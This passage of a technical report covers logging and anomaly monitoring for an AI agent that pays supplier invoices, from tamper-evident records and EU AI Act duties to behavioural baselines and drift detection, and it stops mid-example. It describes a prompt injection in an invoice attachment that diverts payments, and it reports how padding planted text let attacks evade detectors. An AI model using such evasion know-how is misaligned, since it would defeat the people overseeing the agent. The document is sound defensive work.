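The draft lets either the agent's software or its host sign events. If the host signs, an extra `signedBy` field names it, and the host's operator can keep the key out of the agent's process. Keeping the key separate helps against a coding agent that follows a planted instruction to tamper with its own records, but not if the whole host is compromised. If someone steals the key, the draft relies on behavioural monitoring to detect unusual actions and on revocation to stop other systems from accepting the key. A thief who behaves like the real agent could go unnoticed for some time.

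The best check on both limits is a record that the host doesn't control. If the supplier register's own log shows 21 edits by the invoice agent on a day when the chain contains 20, someone should look for the missing one. If the account number in the register doesn't match the keyed hash in the event, either the event is false or a later edit changed the number.

The draft still has gaps. For example, it requires each event to carry a nonce (a value used only once) so that attackers can't replay events from one host to another, but its list of mandatory fields doesn't include one. The event's random identifier might serve this purpose, though the draft doesn't say so.

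### What storage costs

The invoice agent's 140,000 spans a day don't need much space. If a span with content averages 4 kB, the total is:

- 140,000 × 4 kB = 560 MB a day
- 560 MB × 180 days = about 101 GB

Without content, each span takes 0.5 kB, so the same agent needs 70 MB of storage a day, or 12.6 GB over 180 days. Either amount would fit on an ordinary laptop.

The 4 kB average assumes that the company doesn't store the repeated history in each model call. At roughly four characters per token, storing all 24,440 input tokens of a typical session would take about 98 kB, more than the 56 kB total for 14 spans averaging 4 kB each.

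Tamper evidence adds about 150 bytes to each event (64 characters for the previous event's hash and 88 for the signature), or 21 MB a day. That is about 4% of the daily total if events include content and 30% if they don't.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical for a bank whose agents take on new clients. They give no storage figures, and the objection doesn't hold for a single agent of this kind. It is stronger for a large company, because a thousand such agents would produce about 101 TB in 180 days, and coding agents that read whole repositories could each produce much more. Searching and analysing the records may well cost more than storing them.

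### What sampling hides

Sampling means keeping only some of the records. Network engineers have long done this, and Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of logging one packet in every 1,000. Sampling works well for measuring traffic because a random sample has roughly the same averages as the whole. A sample of the invoice agent's sessions would give good estimates of the median number of tool calls and the usual token counts.

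Random sampling is much worse at finding rare events. The thief changed four suppliers' accounts in four separate sessions. If the company keeps 1 session in 100, the chance of losing all four is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. A reviewer needs at least two of the sessions to notice that the changes share one bank account, and the chance of keeping that many is about 0.06%. Keeping 1 session in 10 raises that chance to only about 5%.

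Sampling also means the company takes longer to learn the agent's normal behaviour. The agent normally updates a supplier record in 20 sessions a day. If the company keeps 1 session in 100, it records one of these about every five days, so it would need months to learn what a normal update looks like.

A company can do better by deciding whether to keep a session after it ends, when it knows what happened. It could keep every session that includes a supplier update, an error or a refusal, and sample the rest. For the invoice agent, this would keep all 20 of the day's updates. However, the only sessions certain to be kept are the kinds the company thought to include in the rule. The fraudster with the €400 monthly bills never triggers it, so most of those sessions would be missing when an auditor asked about them.

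Srikumar and Nguyen propose varying the level of monitoring with the risk of each deployment, so that an agent that checks loan applications is monitored more than one that summarises meetings. They also describe a way to reduce analysis without ignoring any traffic. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reduced the computing overhead of its classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more computationally demanding one only on what the first check flagged. Similarly, the invoice company could keep metadata for every session, at 70 MB a day, and keep content for only a sample.

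Sampling can interfere with tamper evidence. If the collector discards an event after the host has numbered it, the gap in the sequence looks the same as a deletion by a thief. The company should sample before numbering, or keep the signed text of each discarded event. That text contains the sequence number and a hash of the event, so the company can show that the event existed without storing its contents.

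### Redaction, access and retention

The records that help an investigator most also reveal the most about people. The invoice agent's recorded content includes the names and email addresses of suppliers' staff, and a sole trader's bank account is personal data too. An agent that handles medical claims or job applications would record far more sensitive material. The company has to decide what to remove, who may read the rest and when to delete it.

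Redaction removes sensitive text before storage, but it can also remove evidence. If a redaction program replaces every account number with the word "ACCOUNT", the thief's number and the supplier's become identical in the records. Sharif's draft calls for hashed or tokenised identifiers where investigators only need to link records. A token here is a meaningless substitute, such as "supplier 218", that can be translated back only by using a separate protected table. The company must redact an event before signing it, because any later change would invalidate the signature.

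Separate permissions for metadata and content protect the text that the company keeps. Sharif also requires companies to make access to the records auditable, so the system should log each time someone reads them. He recommends treating baselines as confidential because they can reveal patterns in users' behaviour. For example, if only one clerk uses an agent, the agent's baseline roughly shows that clerk's working hours.

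Keeping content for a shorter time than metadata is a reasonable compromise. If the invoice company keeps metadata for 180 days but content for only 30, it needs about 27 GB instead of 101 GB and holds much less personal data. However, it may lose the evidence of what caused a problem that stays hidden for more than 30 days. Some of the silent failures Wu documented lasted up to 60 days, so the content from their first weeks would already have been deleted.

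A person may also have a legal right to have their data erased, which conflicts with a chain designed to reveal deletions. Sharif accepts that erasure may damage part of the chain. Keeping the signed text limits the damage here too, since a later reader can still verify that event 5012 existed and when. The company should also record why it erased the event, or a legitimate erasure will look like an attempt to hide something.

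### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that pays business suppliers probably would not. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

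artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the duty to make logging possible. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring after the system is on the market or in use. For most systems the article doesn't list the fields to record, and it doesn't mention hashes or signatures. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. There the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

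Two other articles cover retention. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that deployers must keep automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 of the 2024 Act places a matching duty on providers. A company should check both articles in the current consolidated text before it sets a deletion date, because amendments in 2026 changed many parts of the Act. It should also avoid a 180-day rule, because six calendar months can last 184 days.

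None of these three duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so guides that give 2 August 2026 as the starting date are out of date. The duties now start on:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment
- **2 August 2028** for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It isn't clear how the exception will work for agents, whose owners may replace the model several times a year. An older agent may need compliant logs only if a new model counts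 as a significant change of design.

The amendments also affect deletion schedules. The EU's AI Office now supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and it can order their operators to retain any data it considers necessary to assess compliance. An operator that deletes content after 30 days therefore needs a way to suspend deletion if it receives such an order.

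## Building a baseline of normal behaviour

Now that the invoice agent's records are in safe storage, the company can work out what a normal session looks like. It has to decide whose behaviour to compare each session with, which features to measure and how much history to learn from. These decisions limit what any statistical method can find. For example, a baseline that only counts tool calls will not show that a bank account has changed.

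### Whose behaviour counts as normal

Suppose a clerk who has never dealt with supplier records asks the invoice agent to change a bank account. The agent updates supplier records about 20 times a day, so the session is only slightly unusual for the agent but very unusual for the clerk.

| Compare the session with | What this can reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own past | A change in a steady job | Bad habits from the agent's first day look normal |
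| A peer group | An agent that has always behaved differently from others in its role | Agents with the same role may do different work |
| The same user's earlier requests | A user who suddenly asks for something new | Most users make few requests, and some sessions have no user |
| Sessions with the same type of task | Odd behaviour in an agent that has several jobs | The company needs a reliable label for each task |

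AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends a separate baseline for each agent. That works for the invoice agent but not for an agent that a program creates for a single job and then deletes. For such short-lived agents, the company can build one baseline for all those created from the same template.

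A user's baseline should come from their earlier requests to agents, not from their own logins. Help Net Security points out that an agent may access a system that the person who assigned the task does not use directly. Comparing the agent's activity with that person's logins would raise a false alarm each time this happened.

### Which features to measure

Counts and rates, such as tool calls per session or supplier updates per hour, are the easiest features to measure. A baseline can also include the share of calls that go to each tool (the tool mix), the order of the calls, the data the agent touches, and the meaning of the arguments, such as whether an update changes an address or a bank account. AWS advises companies to track how often an agent hands a case to a person and how many reasoning steps it takes, because gradual changes tend to appear in these measures before they appear in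 response times or error rates.

Features that name particular tools are informative but stop working when the tools change. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, built one simple detector from ten features that name no tool. They measured:

- the number of calls, the number of distinct tools, and the ratio between the two
- how often the agent called the same tool twice in a row
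- the number and share of calls to tools whose names suggest a change, such as "send" or "delete"
- the average and maximum number of arguments, and the average and maximum length of the responses

This detector had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding counts of each named tool raised it to 0.88. But when the researchers hid every tool name, as if all the tools were new, the false-positive rate of the detector with these counts rose from 19% to 66%, while the detector without them was unaffected. Both detectors were trained on labelled attacks as well as normal sessions, so the exact figures may not apply to a baseline built only from normal sessions, but any baseline that lists known tools still needs a way to handle new ones.

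Guessing a tool's effect from its name is also unreliable. The keyword check found only 44% of the tools that an AI assistant judged to change data. A company that knows its own tools can instead mark the ones that change data.

Attackers can control some of the features that detectors use. In Abbasi and colleagues' test data, attacked sessions tended to have shorter tool responses, and the detectors learned to rely on this. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text in each attack, the recall of the detector with named tools fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the longer attacks would still fool an agent.

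The origin of an argument is probably harder to disguise. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records whether each value came from the user's prompt or a tool's response, and whether that response was trusted. The thief's account number came from an untrusted attachment. Genuine address corrections also arrive by email, so the invoice company would need to check both the value's origin and the name of the field that changed.

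### How much history to use

AWS suggests using two to four weeks of history. The invoice agent runs 140,000 sessions in two weeks, which is enough to estimate a median. But two weeks from the middle of a month don't include the month-end rush, so the first rush after monitoring starts might look like an attack.

For other agents, the number of sessions matters more than the number of days. Updates to supplier records occur in 1 in 500 sessions. A company needs about 1,500 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The invoice agent completes that many in under four hours, but an agent with 50 sessions a day would take a month. An agent that writes a report every Monday would have only four sessions after four weeks, too few for any of the statistics below.

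A healthcare security leader told Help Net Security that an authorised user might access the organisation's systems several times in three months and then stay away for up to a year. A four-week baseline would flag that person's return as suspicious. A longer history helps in such cases, but it retains more outdated behaviour if the agent has changed.

### Starting without any history

A new agent has no past sessions to build a baseline from, which is called the cold-start problem. Its first weeks may also be when its owners know least about its faults. Until the agent has a history, they can use test runs, data from a peer group or a written description of the agent's job.

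A simple way to use a peer group is to treat it as a fixed number of earlier sessions. Suppose the company launches a second invoice agent, and similar agents update supplier records in 1% of sessions. The company counts this as 200 imaginary sessions with 2 updates. If the new agent makes 1 update in its first 20 real sessions, the raw rate is 5%, but the combined estimate is:

(1 + 2) / (20 + 200) = 1.4%

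After 10,000 sessions, the 200 imaginary ones make up only 2% of the total. Choosing 200 is a judgement about how closely the peer group resembles the new agent. If the peers handle domestic invoices and the new agent handles foreign ones, a smaller number would be better.

Before the agent handles real money, test runs can show which calls normally follow one another. Hofmeyr and colleagues built a similar baseline for UNIX programs. Testers tend to write straightforward tasks, so the company should include credit notes, unreadable attachments and suppliers that merge. It should also replace the test data with data from real sessions as they accumulate.

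Real sessions need checking too, because an attack in the first week could become part of the baseline. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) builds a baseline from verified records of harmless tool calls. At one minute per session, reviewing a day's 10,000 invoice sessions would take 167 hours, while reviewing a random sample of 300 would take five. Even if the reviewer found nothing wrong in the sample, as many as 1% of all sessions, or 100 a day, could plausibly be bad.

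### Counting calls

For a single number, such as tool calls per session, a company can use a robust score:

robust score = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

Here *x* is the session's value, and MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of past sessions' values from their own median. If the data follow a bell curve, the factor 0.6745 makes the score roughly equal to the number of standard deviations from the centre.

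Suppose nine past sessions had 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 60 calls. The median is 6. The distances from it, in order of size, are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 54, so the MAD is 1. A new session with 14 calls scores:

0.6745 × (14 − 6) / 1 = 5.4

A common cut-off is 3.5, which would flag any session with 12 or more calls. A test based on the ordinary mean and standard deviation would miss the session with 14 calls, because the 60-call session raises the mean to 11.8 and the standard deviation to 18.1. The 14-call session would then be only 0.1 standard deviations above the mean.

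The session with the poisoned invoice has 7 calls and scores 0.67, so this method misses it. The merged suppliers' session has 60 calls and scores 36, although every invoice in it is genuine.

The formula also fails for rare events. The agent makes no supplier updates in 499 out of 500 sessions, so the median and the MAD are both zero, and calculating the score would mean dividing by zero. Counting updates per hour avoids this. The agent averages 0.83 an hour, and the thief caused four within one hour. If updates arrive at random, an hour with four or more occurs about once every four days, so such an hour is a useful hint but weak evidence of theft.

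### Modelling the order of calls

A transition model uses past calls to estimate how likely each call is to follow another. Suppose the agent looked up a supplier 10,000 times yesterday. Its next call found the purchase order 9,000 times and updated the supplier record 20 times, so the estimated probabilities of those transitions are 0.90 and 0.002.

The surprise of a step with probability *p* is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. A step with probability 0.90 has a surprise of 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.002 has a surprise of 9.0 bits. Each extra bit means the step is half as likely.

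The typical invoice session has 7 steps, counting its start and end. If each step has a probability of 0.90, the session's total surprisal is 1.1 bits. The poisoned session has 8 steps, and the update to the supplier record raises its total to 10.0 bits. The transition model flags this session, which the robust score missed. But it flags the day's 20 or so harmless updates just as strongly, because it doesn't take into account what the agent changed.

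A session's total surprise also grows with its length, so 60 ordinary calls would total 9.3 bits, almost as much as the theft. The average avoids this problem but dilutes a rare step in a long session. For example, a 60-call session with one 9.0-bit step would average only 0.3 bits. Better options are to record the most surprising step or to score short runs of calls, much as Hofmeyr and colleagues did.

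The model also needs a probability for steps that it has never seen. Without one, it would assign them zero probability and infinite surprise. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a study of how to estimate agents' reliability from their traces, adds one imaginary count to every possible step:

probability = (count of this step + 1) / (visits to the current state + number of states + 2)

The extra 2 covers the two ways a run can end, success and failure. If each of the invoice agent's seven tools is a state, a step never seen in 10,000 visits to a state has a probability of 1 in 10,009, which is a surprisal of 13.3 bits. After 100 visits, the probability is 1 in 109 and the surprisal is 6.8 bits. A threshold set for a mature baseline could therefore miss new behaviour during the first days.

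This model assumes that the next call depends only on the current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests the assumption by comparing the model with one based on the last two calls, using a standard measure that balances fit against the number of parameters. With seven tools, there are 49 possible pairs of calls but 343 possible triples, so the two-call model needs much more data. Even that model would not link an attachment the agent read at the start of a long session to a payment it made at the end.

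### Combining many features

A one-class method learns only from normal sessions and measures how far a new session departs from them. This suits security work because companies have many normal sessions and few recorded attacks. It can also use many features together. For example, a session with 11 calls may be normal for an invoice with several pages but odd for a one-page invoice.

Isolation forest is a common one-class method. It takes a random sample of sessions, picks a feature at random and splits the sample at a random value of that feature. It repeats this on each resulting group until each session is alone or the method reaches a set number of successive splits. Unusual sessions usually end up alone after fewer splits. The method repeats this with many samples and averages the number of splits for each session.

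Suppose a sample of 256 sessions contains one with 60 calls, while the others have between 4 and 8. If the method splits on the number of calls, the random split value has a 93% chance of falling between 8 and 60, which would isolate the long session in one split. A session with 6 calls needs perhaps eight or more splits to isolate, because many other sessions have similar counts.

The best feature for detecting the poisoned invoice would be a yes-or-no field recording whether a bank account changed. But the method picks features at random. With 10 features, it has about a 34% chance of using this one in the first four splits. With 50, the chance falls to about 8%. Adding unrelated features can therefore make the theft harder to detect. A reviewer also can't tell directly from the score which feature made the session unusual.

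*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each session into a graph of steps and dependencies, then uses a neural network to represent the graph as a list of numbers. The system groups normal sessions into several "benign modes" instead of one average, and scores a new session by its distance from the nearest mode. If the invoice agent's history included some large batches, it might have one mode for those and another for single invoices, and the merged suppliers' session could then look normal.

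The system sets its threshold using only past normal sessions. If the company accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of those sessions fall below. For the invoice agent, this means about 100 false alarms a day even if its behaviour doesn't change. The method assumes that the history is representative, so a legitimate kind of work that is missing from it has no nearby mode and can trigger a false alarm.

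### Learning workflow rules from past sessions

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) turns past sessions into rules that a reviewer can read. One of its test agents recommends hospital departments to patients. It fetches a list of valid symptoms, gets recommendations from a triage tool, then fetches a checklist from each recommended department.

TraceAegis builds its baseline in three steps:

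1. **Assign levels to the tools.** Fetching the symptom list is level 1, triage is level 2 and the departments share level 3. Tools on one level can run in any order.
2. **Split each session into execution units.** A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may need both orthopaedics and psychiatry. TraceAegis splits that session into two units, "symptoms, triage, orthopaedics" and "symptoms, triage, psychiatry". The order of the two departments then no longer matters.
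3. **Write rules.** A language model summarises the conditions for each unit. If past sessions sent knee pain and arm pain to orthopaedics, it merges them into one rule.

TraceAegis first checks whether a new session's units have appeared before. If they have, a language model checks whether the conditions fit. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic, the session passes the first check but should fail the second.

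The researchers tested a clinic agent and a procurement agent, generating 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal sessions for each. Half of the abnormal sessions contained new, malicious sequences, while the rest used familiar sequences for the wrong purpose. The table gives the results with the model DeepSeek-V3. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is best.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 with TraceAegis | F1 with the model alone |
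|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.850 |
| Procurement | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.842 |

The levels contribute most of the benefit. Without them, F1 for the clinic agent fell to 0.756, compared with 0.908 without the written conditions. Results also depend on the language model. In the procurement test, TraceAegis found all 150 new sequences with every model, but missed 20 of the 150 misused ones with DeepSeek-V3 and 86 with the smaller Gemma-3-27B.

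These scores would mean many false alarms in live use. Abbasi and colleagues note in their audit that about half of the test sessions were abnormal. The published figures imply about 10 false alarms in 300 benign clinic sessions (3.3%) and 21 in 300 benign procurement sessions (7%). At those rates, the invoice company would get 330 to 700 false alarms a day.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's vulnerability-detection agent, which testers attacked. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 altered sequences. The researchers call this 94.3% accuracy, but it is recall, and they give no false-positive rate for this test.

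All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, criticises TraceAegis for needing labelled templates for each scenario. Repetition is another problem. If the invoice agent files one payment and then opens the next attachment in the same session, the published procedure would place every tool between those two steps on the same level, so their order would no longer matter. A single batch in the history could remove most of the structure, unless the company first split the batch into separate invoices.

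Mistakes in the history also persist, because new sessions can add relationships between tools but can't remove old ones. If a poisoned session enters the baseline, its sequence of calls remains permitted until someone rebuilds the baseline without that session.

### Declaring what the agent is for

An organisation can also write down what normal behaviour should be. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, does this with an Intent Profile, which a language model extracts from the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the organisation's policies come first and the developer's configuration last. The user's request is not a trusted source, because the user may be mistaken or malicious.

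An Intent Profile has five parts. For the invoice agent, they might say:

- **Purpose:** pay genuine supplier invoices accurately.
- **Functions:** read invoices, match them to orders and file payment requests.
- **Tools:** update supplier records only to correct addresses.
- **Data:** read supplier mail and the register, but not payroll files.
- **Boundaries:** pass any change of bank details to a person.

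A second language model checks a finished session against this profile. The method needs no history, so it avoids the cold start and doesn't learn bad behaviour from past sessions. However, it can only enforce limits stated in the sources. If the policy merely allows the agent to "maintain supplier records", the model may not flag the stolen payment.

Copty and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. The attacks hide instructions in the tools' responses, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. The agents all ran on GPT-4o, and their 10,536 usable sessions consisted of 2,480 successful attacks, 7,959 failed attacks and 97 ordinary sessions. A monitor had to rank the successful attacks above all the other sessions.

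| What the monitor used as its reference | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the session itself | 0.843 |
| The agent's raw configuration | 0.897 |
| The user's request (AlignmentCheck) | 0.909 |
| The Intent Profile | 0.949 |

AlignmentCheck is an open-source monitor that checks whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. The researchers modified it to give a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. The profile ranked sessions better, but AlignmentCheck did better at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Its precision was 95.9%, compared with 75.9% for the profile, and its F1 was 93.5%, compared with 83.8%. A company that adopted the profile would need to choose the threshold carefully.

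The test gives little evidence about false alarms in ordinary work, because 97 sessions are too few and almost all the negative examples are failed attacks. It also covers only planted instructions, not users who ask an agent to do something outside its job. The researchers tested detection of those requests separately on 887 synthetic examples, this time before the agent acted. The average F1 across four classes of request rose from 45% with the raw policies and configuration to 79% with the profile. The labels depend on the same kinds of policy text as the profile, so this test probably favours the method.

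The method could also be expensive, because a language model must read each of the 10,000 daily sessions. Copty and colleagues suggest that a smaller model could read the sessions once a larger one has written the profile, but they have not tested this.

### Does a flexible agent have a stable normal?

The main objection to learned baselines is that the same agent may do one task in several ways. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this by running six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always gave the same response to the same input, so the differences between runs came from the models.

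He compared the order of the tools by counting the insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into another, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. A similarity of 1 means the sequences are identical, and the average was 0.87. For arguments, he measured the overlap between the values in matching steps, which averaged 0.69.

The invoice agent's poisoned session inserts one call into the six of a normal session, so the similarity between the two is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. In Yagubyan's experiment, two benign runs of the same task differed by about as much on average. A monitor that only measures overall similarity would therefore have trouble distinguishing the theft from ordinary variation.

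Monitoring teams usually handle mixed workloads by comparing each session only with others of the same task type. Suppose an office assistant handles both invoices and research. Five invoice sessions had 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7 calls, while five research sessions had 22, 26, 30, 34 and 38. Pooling all ten gives a median of 14.5 and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 9.5, so an invoice session with 14 calls has a modified z-score close to zero. Compared only with the five invoice sessions, it scores 5.4.

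Yagubyan's results give this reply some support. Clearly specified tasks had an average tool-order similarity of 0.89 and an argument overlap of 0.72. For deliberately vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the figures were 0.79 and 0.52. Runs were correct 90% of the time when tool order was consistent and 61% when it was not, while differences in arguments had no clear effect. A baseline should probably be stricter about the order of calls than about exact wording, with separate checks for dangerous arguments such as account numbers.

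The study is limited because Yagubyan worked alone, with a small set of tasks and models that are now old. He also repeated identical requests, but real invoices differ, so live behaviour may vary more.

*Automata from Agent Traces* gives further evidence that agents behave regularly. It builds one finite-state machine, a map of the states a process can be in and the moves between them, from the sessions in each of twelve public datasets. The maps have 7 to 43 states, yet they reproduce new sessions from the same datasets with a fitness of at least 0.997, where 1 is perfect. High fitness is not enough to make a map a good detector, because a map that allowed every move would also reproduce every session, including attacks. Still, the small size of the maps counts against the claim that agents have no regular structure.

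Comparing by task also has drawbacks. If the invoice company kept a separate baseline for each of 2,000 suppliers, each baseline would get an average of only five sessions a day. The task label must also be reliable. A label based on the mailbox that received the message is fairly safe, but if a model chooses the label after reading an attachment, text planted there could influence the choice. The objection is therefore strong for a general assistant that receives vague requests, but much weaker for an agent with one clear job.

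### How the methods handle the same four sessions

The table applies each method to the poisoned invoice and the three simpler sessions from the start of the report. The entries follow from how the methods work and are not test results.

| Method | Poisoned invoice | Merged suppliers, all genuine | Purchase-order check skipped from the first day | False bills of €400 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
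| Robust score on calls | Misses it | False alarm | Misses it | Misses them |
| Transition model | Flags it, along with about 20 harmless updates | False alarm if batches are rare | Misses it if small invoices often skip the same step | Misses them |
| Isolation forest | May flag it if bank changes are a feature | Probably a false alarm | Probably misses it | Misses them |
| TraceAegis | Flags it if past updates changed only addresses | False alarm if the history has no batches | Learns it as normal | Misses them |
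| Intent Profile | Flags it if the profile restricts bank changes | Correctly accepts it | Flags it if the profile includes the rule | Misses them |

All five methods miss the false bills, because the agent handles them exactly as it handles genuine ones. To catch this fraud, the company needs information from outside the session, such as whether anyone ordered or received the services.

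## Keeping the baseline valid as the agent changes

A baseline summarises past behaviour, and most agents change within weeks or months. Suppose the company adds a tax-number check to every invoice session, a step that never occurred in the agent's history. The transition model above would assign that step an even lower probability than the supplier update in the poisoned session. With the old baseline, the model would flag all 10,000 sessions a day, and the alert for the stolen payment would be one among thousands.

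Gradual growth has the same effect. If invoices increase by 2% a month and the company alerts on any day more than 20% above a frozen baseline, an ordinary day will trigger an alert from the tenth month on. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day. The company therefore has to update its baseline, but a careless update can record an attack as normal behaviour.

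### What causes drift

| What changes | Possible effect on the invoice agent | Where the company can learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone model | Makes an extra lookup, or looks things up in a different order | Model name on each `chat` span |
| Prompt | Passes more cases to a person | Version or hash of the standing instructions |
| Tools | Makes calls that have no history | Deployment log |
| Workload | Handles longer invoices, or more of them | Volume and length of incoming mail |

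The backbone model is probably the hardest of these to track, because its provider may update it without the company doing anything. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposed framework for banks' agents, recommends regularly checking through the provider's interface which version is running. It also recommends comparing a hash of the prompt with the registered hash each time the agent runs, and suspending the agent if the two differ.

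An agent's behaviour can also change because of memories it keeps between sessions. *DriftGuard* (2026) measures whether a memory alters which tool the agent calls next, the arguments it passes or the order of its calls. It scores the later consequences separately, since a changed action may do no harm.

New tools can also change which detector works best. Abbasi and colleagues found that the ranking of detectors changed once only about half of the calls went to tools from the training data. The invoice agent would reach that point if the company replaced three of the six tools in a typical session. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed the problem.

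Accuracy figures may not reveal drift. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) simulated a system whose outputs narrowed from 20 categories to 3 over five weeks while its accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88. Normalised entropy, one of the study's own measures, was still 0.973 in the fourth week, when only 8 categories remained. The figures imply that Pandey rescaled it each week to the categories still in use, which hid the narrowing. A baseline should therefore continue to include tools the agent has stopped calling. Pandey set the accuracy values in advance, so the simulation shows that such a change can go unnoticed, but not how often it does.

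AWS advises teams to distinguish between changes in the inputs (data drift), changes in how the agent responds to them (concept drift) and falls in output quality (performance drift). The invoice company could do this by running the same 200 old invoices through a test copy of the agent every week. If the copy handles them as before but live sessions look different, the work has probably changed rather than the agent.

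### Matching shifts to deployment events

Sharif's event format, described earlier, requires a signed event for each deployment change. An abrupt shift in behaviour with no such event before it should raise an alert.

Suppose the median number of tool calls per session rises from 6 to 7 on a Monday. If the log contains a signed event from 8 a.m. that adds the tax-number tool, and the extra call in each session goes to that tool, the new tool explains the rise. Without such an event, someone may have edited the prompt or replaced a software library with a malicious version, and an investigator should check those possibilities first.

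The company should attribute to an event only the changes that the event could plausibly cause. If supplier updates rise from 20 to 60 a day on the same Monday, the tax check is not a plausible cause. If the company attributed every change to a release, a thief could wait for the next one and act while everyone expects odd behaviour. The company could run the new version on test invoices before release and attach the expected changes to the event, so that a program can compare them with the actual changes.

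The signature shows who approved a release, but it doesn't show that the release is safe. A malicious library that arrives in a routine update will have a valid event, and Sharif says companies still need to check software before deploying it. Workload can also change without a deployment, such as when two suppliers merge, so the finance team would have to record those changes separately.

### Measuring a changed tool mix

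Suppose the invoice agent also answers auditors' questions, using one tool to search payment records, another to open a single record and a third to export many. Last month, 50% of the tool calls for this work were searches, 40% opened a record and 10% were exports. Today the shares were 30%, 40% and 30%.

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between two such mixes. It compares each mix with the average of the two:

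JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

Here *p* is a tool's old share, *q* is its new share and *m* is the average of the two. The result ranges from 0 bits for identical mixes to 1 bit for mixes with no tool in common.

| Tool | Old share | New share | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50% | 30% | 40% | 0.018 bits |
| Open | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 bits |
| Export | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.038 bits |
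| **Total** | | | | **0.056 bits** |

Exports contribute about two-thirds of the total, so a reviewer should look at them first. The measure does not distinguish increases from decreases, so a fall in exports from 30% to 10% would produce the same total.

To interpret a divergence of 0.056 bits, the company needs to know how much the mix normally varies. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) gives a way to estimate how much of the divergence is due to chance. If the old mix is fixed and nothing has changed, 8 × the number of new calls × the divergence in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for random variation. One bit is 0.693 nats, so 0.056 bits is 0.039 nats. With three tools, this product exceeds 5.99 by chance about 5% of the time.

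- **20 calls:** 8 × 20 × 0.039 = 6.2, which chance would produce on about one day in 20.
- **1,000 calls:** 8 × 1,000 × 0.039 = 310, which chance alone would practically never produce.

Many companies instead use the Population Stability Index, a related measure, and treat any value above 0.25 as a significant change. The auditors' example scores 0.32 whether it is based on 20 calls or 1,000. Ba objects to such fixed cut-offs because their error rates depend on the number of categories and observations. The index is also undefined if a tool has no calls in one of the periods, which happens whenever the company adds a tool. Jensen–Shannon divergence is still defined in that case.

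With 60,000 agent calls, Ba's test would flag a shift in the call mix from 50/40/10 percent to 49.5/40/10.5 percent, which hardly matters. The test also assumes independent observations, but calls in one session depend on one another, and a single large batch can change the day's mix.

The company can avoid that assumption by calculating the divergence for several dozen past days and checking how high it normally goes. It should compare sessions with sessions and days with days, because short stretches of behaviour vary far more than daily totals. *AgentMark* (2026) measured repeated runs of the same agents and found divergences of 0.07 to 0.08 at the first step and 0.18 to 0.46 overall. A value of 0.056 could therefore be noise in one session but a clear change in a day's total.

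### Adding up small changes

Some lasting changes are too small to stand out on any one day. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the daily excess:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − mean − slack)

Here *x(t)* is today's value. The slack is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half the smallest shift worth detecting. The sum can't fall below zero, so low values in quiet weeks can't offset a later rise. The company raises an alarm when the sum reaches a set threshold.

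The invoice agent averages 20 supplier updates a day. If they occur at random, the standard deviation is about 4.5. Suppose the company wants to detect a lasting increase of 4 a day, so it sets the slack at 2 and the alarm height at 22:

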